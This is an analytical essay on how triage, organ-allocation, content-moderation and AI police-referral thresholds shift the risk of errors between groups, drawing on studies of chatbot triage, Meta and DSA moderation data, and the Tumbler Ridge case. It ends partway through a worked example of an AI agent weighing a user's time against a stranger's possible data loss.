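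Önler, Serin and Caglar (2026), in *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application*, show how over-triage can overload a queue. In a Turkish emergency department, 2,274 stable walk-in patients answered questions on a tablet, and then a clinician who could not see the app's result assessed them. The app rated 51.1% of patients more urgent than the clinician did and 6.3% less urgent. It classed 1,902 people as urgent, while clinicians classed 1,238 as urgent. It put 43.3% of patients in "very urgent", the highest category it could assign, compared with 13.6% for clinicians.

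The app recognised 93.9% of the urgent patients, but if a hospital had used its ratings to order the queue, about 740 people who did not need priority would have been given the same priority. The app's pain slider may have been part of the cause. For complaints such as headache and back pain, patients who reported no warning signs rated their pain on a slider that started at 5 out of 10, and a rating of 5 was enough for the app to rate them urgent. Anyone who confirmed the starting position would have moved ahead of patients whom the app rated less urgent.

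### A worked case with the trauma targets

The American College of Surgeons wants the tools that decide which injured patients go to a trauma centre to keep under-triage below 5% and over-triage below 35%. Whether a tool meets these targets depends on which of two definitions one uses. Choi and colleagues define under-triage as the share of real emergencies that the tool misses (the false-negative rate) and over-triage as the share of non-emergencies that it sends in (the false-positive rate). The older Cribari matrix defines under-triage as the share of emergencies among the patients who were not sent, and over-triage as the share of non-emergencies among those who were.

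Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have emergencies. Under the first definition, the targets allow at most 2 missed emergencies and 332 needless referrals. The table compares a system at those limits with one that refers almost no one.

| System | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Under- / over-triage, false-negative and false-positive rates | Under- / over-triage, Cribari matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
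| At the limits | 2 of 50 | 332 of 950 | 4.0% / 34.9% | 0.3% / 87.4% |
| Sends only 15 patients | 40 of 50 | 5 of 950 | 80.0% / 0.5% | 4.1% / 33.3% |

The second system misses four out of five emergencies but still meets both targets on the Cribari definition, because the 40 missed emergencies are only about 4% of the 985 people it did not send. The first definition is better for working out who bears the risk because it measures under-triage as a share of the people who have emergencies. The under-triage rates for emergencies below use that definition.

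At the limits, the first system sends in about 7 people needlessly for each emergency it catches. Someone who counts a missed emergency as nine needless visits might think that a bargain. The average is misleading, however, because the last few emergencies are the hardest to find. Suppose the same system could use any of three cut-offs:

| Cut-off | Emergencies missed | Needless referrals | Extra needless referrals per extra emergency caught |
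|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 100 | – |
| Middle | 5 | 180 | 16 |
| Trauma targets | 2 | 332 | 51 |

If a missed emergency is nine times as bad as a needless referral, the strict cut-off is the best of the three. Insisting on the trauma targets means treating a missed emergency as at least as bad as about 51 needless referrals. That may be right for major injuries, but the ratio is not obvious from a 5% target.

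Choi and colleagues could not meet both targets with their score. Their best cut-offs gave 30.94% over-triage and 9.17% under-triage, or roughly 103,000 false alarms and 22 of the 240 deaths missed. In the age groups that included children under five, under-triage was three to five times the target, so a hospital that checked only the overall rate would not see how much of the risk fell on its youngest patients.

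### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that offers guidance on symptoms and on how soon to see a clinician, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions, two for each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient mentioned an obstacle to getting care, and whether the patient repeated someone else's false reassurance or alarm. This made 16 variants of each vignette and 960 responses in total.

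The prompt required one of four answers: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level. For half the vignettes they accepted only one answer, and ChatGPT Health did worst on these at the two ends of the scale:

| Correct level | Responses | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% |
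| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% |

It under-triaged 33 of the 64 emergency responses (52%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged 83 of the 128 non-urgent responses (65%), mostly by one level.

The 52% figure comes from 64 responses to only four vignettes about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), a referee objected that variations which hardly change the output do not amount to 960 separate tests. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health under-triaged in none of 128 responses. The 52% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the service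 misses emergencies in general, but better evidence of a weakness with patients who are getting worse but are not yet critically ill. In one asthma case, the response identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing ventilation, then played it down partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Some other errors depended on details that should not have mattered. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when the case description gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. Where two triage levels were acceptable, adding someone else's reassurance or alarm raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. A patient whose family plays down illness could therefore get different advice from one who lives alone. The test found no significant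 effect of race, but its results are compatible with an under-triage rate from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher for Black patients than for white patients, so they don't rule out a serious disparity.

### Why moving one threshold cannot correct both errors

A triage scale with four levels of urgency has three cut-offs. ChatGPT Health's errors in non-urgent cases were mostly at the lowest cut-off, between staying at home and seeing a doctor within weeks. Its errors in emergencies were at the highest, between seeing a doctor within two days and going to the emergency department. Lowering every cut-off would catch more emergencies but send even more people with sore throats to a doctor, while raising every cut-off would send fewer of them but miss more emergencies.

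The lowest cut-off could go up while the highest comes down, and each change would affect different patients. ChatGPT Health sent none of the non-urgent patients to an emergency department, so lowering the highest cut-off would mainly send there people who needed a doctor within a day or two. But separate cut-offs work only if the system ranks patients correctly. If it ranks a dangerous asthma attack as less urgent than a bad back, no cut-off will send in the patient with asthma without also sending in the one with back pain.

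In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how well language models estimate risk from how they weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. They asked the models for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. They then calculated the relative weight on the two errors that best explained each model's choices. The models ranked patients well, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99 on the main set of cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of the emergencies with a false-positive rate of about 10%, while the other model families caught 94% to 100% with false-positive rates of 12% to 28%. Much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage therefore looks like an unstated preference against sending people to hospital.

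Yamin and colleagues could not query ChatGPT Health, so they used GPT-5-mini, the model it reportedly ran on. When they told this model that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. The change therefore helped patients with emergencies without shifting risk to other patients. This improvement was possible because the service had caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates allowed at the same false-positive rate. No single weighting of missed emergencies against needless referrals explains this shortfall, which suggests that the service did not weigh them consistently.

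Models also used different exchange rates when nobody specified one, and the rate changed with how much the model reasoned. An operator that switches to a newer model could therefore shift risk between patients and the queue without meaning to. Stating the desired rate in the prompt only partly fixes this. Claude models adjusted in the right direction but not as far as instructed, and some smaller models with reasoning turned off barely adjusted. Developers can instead build the rate into training, as one team did by penalising a paediatric triage model's two kinds of error unequally.

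The threshold formula also needs a probability that matches how often emergencies occur, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor substitute. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that 95.6% of the confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 missed emergencies. A rule that passed low-confidence answers to a clinician would have caught none of them. Yamin and colleagues also found that most models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, but if a model ranks patients soundly, a hospital can still set a usable cut-off. Clinicians review a sample of local cases, and the hospital chooses an exchange rate between missed emergencies and false alarms, then finds the cut-off on the model's own scale that gives the lowest total loss.

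### The dispute over the test's format

OpenAI told Pulse Today, a news site for British family doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) make this objection in the most detail in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, pointing out that the test made the system choose one letter, banned clarifying questions and told it to use only the information in the message.

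They gave the original vignettes to six other models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, under-triage was 17% with the original prompt. It rose to 50% when they rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and fell to 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases with a single letter. In every free-text "miss", the model advised seeing a doctor the same day, which the scoring counted as less urgent than going to the emergency department. Many answers were also conditional, such as telling a patient with diabetes to measure their glucose and go to hospital if it was high.

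This is good evidence against quoting 52% as the rate at which chatbots miss emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, however, so their results do not show that it triages safely. They also no longer claim that natural conversation improves triage in general, because free text made the results slightly worse on the original cases. The physician who checked their results did not agree that the asthma patient needed the emergency department at once. If the case was borderline, part of the disagreement is about how many needless visits to accept to avoid a death, because a doctor who calls such a case an emergency accepts more of them.

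*Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own, but accuracy fell sharply when members of the public supplied the information. Some left out details and others misread the answer, so more realistic conversations do not necessarily make the advice safer. A system that asks follow-up questions gives users a chance to supply missing details.

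### Later tests and the evidence from real patients

CARE-Bench tests whether systems ask for more information when they should. It reveals each case in stages and checks whether the model's next step is right. When the right step was to ask, the 11 models did so only 33.5% of the time, even with a prompt to be brief, safe and action-oriented. The test also shows how much the models' errors differ. The table converts the percentages for three of the models into counts, out of 146 points where the patient needed professional care and 123 where the model should have advised self-care or asked for more information.

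| Model, with the prompt | Overall score (macro-F1) | Missed care | Unnecessary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.4 | 26 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.3 | 8 | 70 |
| Gemini Pro | 46.9 | 93 | 18 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score of the models tested. GPT-5.5 missed 18 fewer cases that needed care than Haiku did, but made 27 more unnecessary recommendations. On these figures, anyone who thinks missed care is more than one and a half times as bad as unnecessary care should prefer GPT-5.5. The overall score doesn't show this because it doesn't account for the difference in harm between the two errors.

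Other tests confirm that under-triage varies widely. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Kanhere and Narasimhan (2026) gave six models nurse-patient conversations a few turns at a time. The models' ratings clustered around medium urgency, as Ramaswamy and colleagues had also found. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the best model scored 0.295 and three clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.929.

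A company can also commit to limits before it sees the results. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, did this for an assistant made by their employer, Verily. On synthetic cases, it under-triaged 28 of 406 urgent patients (6.9%), above the 5% limit, and over-triaged 40 of 364 others (11.0%), below the 30% limit. It would have to catch 8 more urgent cases to meet the first limit, and could make 69 more needless escalations without exceeding the second. A lower threshold for escalation might meet both limits, if the assistant ranks patients well enough. Verily published both the limits and the failure, which let outsiders see which patients its product was putting at risk.

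There is much less evidence from real patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found four prospective studies of such tools in actual use. All four tools followed fixed rules or decision trees, so the review does not show how safe chatbots are. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies used different definitions of both. The 2% figure included only missed urgent cases that could have led to harm. The study with 17.2% under-triage counted many of its under-triaged cases as safe, and so reported that 97.6% of its results were "safe".

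None of the four studies followed patients long enough to measure harm directly. None compared triage accuracy between groups of patients, although two had collected enough data to do so. A tool could therefore send older patients home too often and younger ones to hospital too often, and its published error rates might still look acceptable.

### Ranking patients for a scarce liver

When there are too few places to treat everyone above a threshold, a system has to rank patients, and moving one up moves another down. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the United Kingdom's organ donation service, introduced the Transplant Benefit Score in 2018 to rank most adults waiting for a liver donated after brain death. Patients in immediate danger have a separate, faster route.

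When a liver becomes available, the score combines 21 facts about each patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood test results, with 7 about the donor. It then estimates

benefit = expected survival over the next five years with this liver − expected survival over the next five years without a transplant

The liver goes first to the patient with the highest benefit. The second term measures need, and the difference between the two measures what the transplant would add. Because both stop at five years, someone who would live for thirty years after a transplant gets no more credit than someone who would live for six. Two invented patients show the effect, with survival in years:

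| Patient | Next five years: with / without transplant | Five-year benefit | Whole life: with / without transplant | Lifetime benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 4.6 / 3.4 | 1.2 | 30 / 6 | 24 |
| Aged 62 | 4.3 / 2.6 | 1.7 | 14 / 3.5 | 10.5 |

The older patient gets the liver under the five-year rule, and the younger one would get it under a lifetime rule, although the medical facts are the same.

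In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that this happens in practice. Most recipients survive for at least five years, so the first term is similar for nearly everyone, and the ranking depends mostly on the risk of dying without a transplant. Age raises that risk, so a younger patient has to be much sicker to reach the same score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were.

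Attia and colleagues (2023) reported in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that the score could predict longer survival without a transplant for a patient with liver cancer than for a similar patient without cancer. That lowers the apparent benefit of a transplant and moves the cancer patient down the list. A likely cause is that doctors list cancer patients while their livers still work fairly well, and remove them if the tumour grows too large. The records would then contain few of the deaths that untreated cancer causes.

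The main defence of the score is that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, as Allen and colleagues (2024) found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They also found that survival after joining the list improved. These findings strongly support the scheme over the previous one, which offered livers to regional centres first. They give less support to the five-year horizon, because a national scheme with a longer horizon might also have saved lives, and average outcomes can improve even if young patients do worse.

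There are better reasons for a short horizon. Predictions become less reliable over longer periods, and a lifetime horizon would push older patients down the list, much as the present one disadvantages younger patients. Someone who wants to protect the worst-off might also favour whoever is likely to die soonest, at any age, but that would be a reason to rank by need alone. A score meant to measure benefit should not leave out most of what a 30-year-old stands to gain. A ten-year horizon, or extra weight for years lost early in life, would be a reasonable compromise, and a lottery could decide between patients whose scores are too close to tell apart. The five-year limit was still in place when Narayanan and colleagues wrote in November 2024.

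### When a score predicts the wrong thing

A ranking can also shift risk because its designers chose a convenient substitute for what they wanted to measure. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for programmes with extra nursing help and closer follow-up. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital.

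The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. Sick people use more care, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care. The algorithm did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups. It still gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, because less money had been spent on them.

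The hospital automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to qualify. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The original selection had left these additional Black patients at risk of going without help while healthier people received it.

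At any given score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, so moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem. Changing what the algorithm predicted helped. When the researchers trained new models on the same hospital's data, Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group if the model predicted total cost and 26.7% if it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. They then worked with the algorithm's maker on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

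## How content moderation divides errors between speakers and the people moderation protects

Online platforms moderate content by screening posts for material that breaks the law or their own rules. A moderation threshold divides risk between the people who write posts and the people those posts may hurt, much as a triage threshold divides it between a caller and the other patients waiting.

### A post's path through the system

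Suppose somebody comments under a councillor's post that people like her should be hanged. A classifier scores the comment from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the rule against threats. In this invented system, the platform automatically removes anything above 0.95. Between 0.7 and 0.95, it shows the comment to fewer people and sends it to a human reviewer. Below 0.7, it leaves the comment up unless somebody reports it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) describes how automated systems now make almost all such decisions, while people mostly measure how well the systems perform. All three researchers work for Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

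In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets a person whose comment was removed complain to the platform and then go to an independent dispute body. A person who reported a post that the platform left up can do the same.

If the platform removes an innocent post, the author bears the harm and may lose an audience or, if the whole account is removed, an income. Reducing a post's reach does less damage, but the author may never find out. If the platform misses a threat, most of the harm falls on the target. If it misses a scam, the readers who lose money are harmed. Authors and readers are users of the platform, while a target without an account is a third party.

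Speakers and the people moderation protects overlap. Someone who quotes abuse they received in order to complain about it may have their own post removed, and a target of abuse who stops posting out of fear also loses a chance to speak.

### When violations are rare

Suppose 1,000 of a platform's 1 million daily posts break its rules. If a classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the platform removes 900 violating posts and 9,990 innocent ones, so about eleven of every twelve removals are mistakes. The table compares this setting with two that require a higher classifier score before the platform removes a post. All the error rates are hypothetical.

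| Score needed for removal | Violating posts removed | Violating posts missed | Innocent posts removed | Share of removals that are correct | Share of all decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | 100 | 9,990 | 8.3% | 98.99% |
| Middle | 700 | 300 | 999 | 41.2% | 99.87% |
| High | 400 | 600 | 100 | 80.0% | 99.93% |
| Remove nothing | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | – | 99.90% |

Moving from the high setting to the middle one removes about 3 more innocent posts for each extra violation caught, and moving from the middle to the low one removes about 45. By the reasoning behind the triage threshold, the second move makes sense only if missing a violation is at least 45 times as bad as removing an innocent post. That is plausible for a bomb threat but not for a crude insult, so a platform needs different thresholds for different rules.

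Human review can help both groups. If reviewers check all 10,890 posts flagged at the low setting and judge 95% of them correctly, the platform removes 855 violating posts and about 500 innocent ones. Both figures are better than at the middle setting, but the platform has to pay for 10,890 reviews a day. A platform that cuts its review staff saves money, but speakers and targets then bear more of the errors.

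Real violations can be almost as rare as in this example. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tested caught most of the hateful tweets without flagging many that weren't hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that the classifiers scored highest, so removing that group would take down roughly 21 other tweets for each hateful one. Many of the false alarms were offensive but didn't attack a protected group, and some only quoted or mentioned hate.

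Reviewers could still use the ranking to decide where to look first. In a simulation using the company's reported numbers of moderators, review prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Preventing 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. If that estimate is roughly right, much of this harm was avoidable, because the company could have afforded to prevent it. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted.

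### Meta's decision to miss more

In January 2025, Meta chose to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, acknowledged that the company would catch less harmful material. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, automated systems would focus on severe violations such as terrorism and drugs, and Meta would review less severe ones only after a user reported them. Meta also allowed some criticism of immigrants, women and transgender people that it had previously banned. Relaxing a rule, unlike raising the threshold for removal, means that the posts it newly allows no longer count as missed violations, however much they hurt their targets.

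Speakers appear to have benefited. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by more than 75%. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of reliability. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) first reported global precision, at more than 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* listed about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Because this series began after the policy change, it cannot show whether the change made removals more reliable.

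Meta also says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of all content. At that rate, it could wrongly remove up to 100 million of every 100 billion posts. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of false positives.

Meta tracks what its audience sees by estimating prevalence, the share of content views that include violating material. Its first report after the change showed more bullying, harassment and violent content on Facebook, but little movement in most other categories. In the first half of 2026, prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributed to world events. Prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% after Meta began using large language models to find more of it. Some earlier estimates had also changed because retrained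 reviewers labelled the samples differently.

Prevalence is an average over all content views, so it can stay flat while a few people receive far more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, checked for this in nearly 8 million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, comparing the six months before the change with the six months after. The counts come from Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, and the last column adjusts them for the number of comments.

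| Type of comment | Before | After | Per million comments, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | – |
| Threats of violence | 1,800 | 7,600 | 820 and 1,360 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 3,140 and 5,360 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 7,140 and 7,130 |

The number of threats rose more than fourfold, but threats as a share of comments rose by only about two thirds, and the share that was bullying did not change. Much of the increase in threats therefore came from the greater volume of comments. That does not lessen the politicians' exposure to threats, and Meta's decision to recommend more political posts probably contributed to the volume.

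The study is weaker evidence about the effect of the moderation change itself. A new president took office at the start of the second period, the study had no comparison group, and the language models that classified the comments were only about 79% accurate. Meta questioned the conclusions and said the prevalence of hate speech had stayed stable throughout 2025.

According to the same account, Meta's automatic removals of harmful content fell from 35 million to 17.2 million between the two periods, while user reports rose only from 3 million to 3.5 million. If half of the 17.8 million fewer removals would have been mistakes, the change left up 8.9 million permissible posts and 8.9 million violating ones. If only a tenth would have been mistakes, it left up 1.8 million permissible posts and 16 million violating ones. Meta's average precision does not show which share is closer to the truth,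 because the company probably gave up the removals its classifiers were least sure about. Relying on user reports also leaves more of the work to the people being targeted, since somebody usually has to read a threat before reporting it.

### Error rates under the Digital Services Act

The DSA requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since the second half of 2025, a common reporting template has included accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), precision, and recall (the share of violations that the system catches). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the first results from eight platforms.

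| Platform | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0 | 96.0 | 52.0 |
| Instagram | 100.0 | 97.0 | 73.0 |
| LinkedIn | 99.0 | 98.0 | 87.0 |
| Pinterest | 92.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| Snapchat | 84.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 |
| TikTok | 91.8 | 97.6 | 93.8 |
| X | 98.8 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9 | 86.4 | 0.15 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7 | 96.3 | 99.96 |

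Taken at face value, Facebook's figures mean that its system made almost no mistakes yet missed nearly half of all violations. This is possible when violations are rare. If only one post in a thousand breaks the rules, a system that removes nothing is 99.9% accurate. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a platform protects the people whom violating posts target. YouTube's accuracy for user content is 98.9%, even though its reported recall implies that it missed nearly every violation.

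The platforms also seem to have tested their systems on different mixtures of posts. If TikTok calculated all three of its figures from one set, about 96% of the posts in that set must have broken the rules. Facebook's figures fit a set in which violations were rare. Snapchat's three figures cannot all come from one set, because its precision and recall would imply an accuracy of at least 89%, higher than the accuracy it reported. Ranking the companies by these figures would therefore reveal little about which treats speakers or targets better.

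The law does not specify how platforms should calculate accuracy. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, a company may have reviewers check a random sample of decisions, or it may count as correct any decision that nobody successfully appealed. Under the second method, a company can improve its score by rejecting more appeals.

Appeal results also don't measure how often platforms make mistakes, because people are more likely to appeal when they think a decision was wrong. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed, but a platform that is right in 96% of its removals could still lose 30% of its appeals. The same selection affects the *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body that disagreed with the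 platform in 52% of the removals it reviewed and 63% of the cases in which the platform had left a post up. These figures show that both kinds of error occur, but not which is more common.

### Errors that depend on the language

Error rates also differ between languages. In Tonneau and colleagues' tests, classifiers did especially badly in non-European languages, and worse in English than in several other European languages. A platform that relies on such a classifier may remove more innocent posts and miss more abuse in Arabic than in German. Better training data or more reviewers could reduce both kinds of error.

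Staffing widened the gap between languages. In the simulation, preventing most exposure to hate took about 1,000 moderators in German and at least ten times as many in Arabic for a similar result. With the reported staffing, exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Actual removals in 2022 did not differ clearly between languages, although hateful tweets were so rare that only a large difference would have been visible. The evidence for unequal protection therefore comes mainly from the tools and the staffing.

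The DSA requires the largest platforms to report accuracy separately for each official EU language, which should expose such gaps. In the first round of reports, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country. In a country with several languages, a national average can hide poor accuracy for speakers of a minority language.

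### When a chat service decides whether to call the police

AI chat services also score what people write and act when the score passes a threshold. Refusing too readily turns away a nurse asking about overdoses, but refusing too rarely may help a poisoner. A service that restricts users who seem to be children will restrict some adults and miss some teenagers. Reporting a user to the police is the most serious step, because people who never used the service can die if it misses a real case.

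On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at her former school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its staff flagged her conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police. The company said it had not identified credible or imminent planning (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says*, 2026). Its rule for reporting users to the police at the time required an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" (Geist, *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, 2026).

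On 26 February, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had made its referral criteria more flexible. A conversation could now justify a referral even if the user did not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts would help assess difficult cases. OpenAI wrote that it would have referred the account it banned in June 2025 if the new criteria had applied then. It also disclosed that the shooter had opened a second account after the ban, as BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports. When Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed, OpenAI did not answer.

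British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in an American court in September 2026. The province alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal*. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that, according to the province's attorney general, OpenAI has refused to share the shooter's messages. Without them, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI misapplied its old rule or the rule itself was too strict.

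A lower threshold invades more people's privacy, and most of those people are innocent because attackers are so rare. Suppose 100 of a service's 100 million users are planning an attack. A strict rule refers 30 of them to the police, along with one in a million of everybody else, or about 100 innocent people. A looser rule refers 60 of them and one in 100,000 of everybody else, or about 1,000 innocent people. The looser rule finds 30 more attackers but also sends the police the private conversations of 900 more innocent people, such as users who were writing fiction or describing thoughts they would never act on.

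Referring thirty innocent people to the police for each extra attacker might be justified if officers make discreet enquiries and often prevent a killing. It would be much harder to defend if armed officers turn up at the homes of people in a mental health crisis. A lower threshold also affects users who are never referred, because staff read more private conversations. People who know this may stop telling a chatbot, or anybody else, about violent thoughts. The police must also look for 60 attackers among 1,060 referrals. Geist opposes making more police reports the main response and calls for greater transparency instead.

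A sensible compromise would set a low threshold for review by trained staff and a much higher one for contacting the police. OpenAI's use of outside experts is a step in that direction. The company says it would refer this account today, but that is weak evidence that the new rule is good, because the outcome is now known. Better evidence would be how many other accounts it refers under the rule and how many of those users turn out to be dangerous.

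### Judging the pattern or the individual case

The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argues in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that platforms make so many decisions that mistakes are certain, so choosing a rule means choosing which mistakes to make. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she criticises regulators for focusing on appeals about individual posts. An appeal may restore one post, but it doesn't change the threshold that led to the removal, so the system will keep removing similar posts. She wants regulators to examine how companies design and staff their systems, and what pattern of errors results.

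This is the right way to choose a threshold. In the example of 1 million posts, the low setting removes 45 more innocent posts for each extra violation it catches, which no one could learn from a single case. Appeals also favour people with the time and confidence to use them. They rarely help an audience that does not know what it missed or a target who has given up reporting.

The reply is that a platform still has obligations to each person it treats wrongly, even if its decisions are good overall. Someone who loses an account by mistake has a complaint of the kind contractualists recognise, and the platform cannot answer it by pointing out that 91% of its removals are correct. The DSA's two stages of appeal reflect this view.

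The remedy is often slow or ineffective. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and its decisions do not bind the platforms. A Czech photographer who challenged Facebook's removal of a blurred nude in December 2025 did not get the picture back until March 2026. In 72% of its decisions, mostly about suspended accounts, the centre never received the content from the platform and decided for the user by default, which does not necessarily restore the account.

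Douek's approach and individual remedies can support each other, because successful appeals are evidence about the system. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises to make mistakes in no more than 3% of its removals. If it removes 1 million posts and later reverses 47,000 of those removals as mistakes, its error rate is at least 4.7%, however few people appealed. A low number of successful appeals does not prove that the error rate is low, since it may only mean that people did not bother to appeal or that the platform turned them down. Groups that appeal less will also have fewer of their wrongful removals counted.

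A fast remedy can also justify a lower threshold for removing posts. If a platform restores innocent posts within an hour, removing them does less harm, so the platform can reasonably remove more doubtful posts to protect targets. It should be more cautious if restoring them takes three months. This reasoning does not apply to police referrals, because no appeal can undo a needless police visit or a missed attack, so the service has to review each case carefully before deciding whether to refer it.

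## How AI agents trade their user's goals against harm to third parties

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to free up space on a drive that hundreds of people share. The agent finds a large folder that nobody has opened for a year. Deleting it would save the user 30 minutes of sorting through files, but there is a 2% chance that the folder holds the only copy of 40 hours of a stranger's work.

Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, so the stranger's expected loss is 0.02 × 2,400 = 48 minutes. If w is the weight of the stranger's time relative to the user's, deleting the folder is worthwhile only when

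30 > 48w

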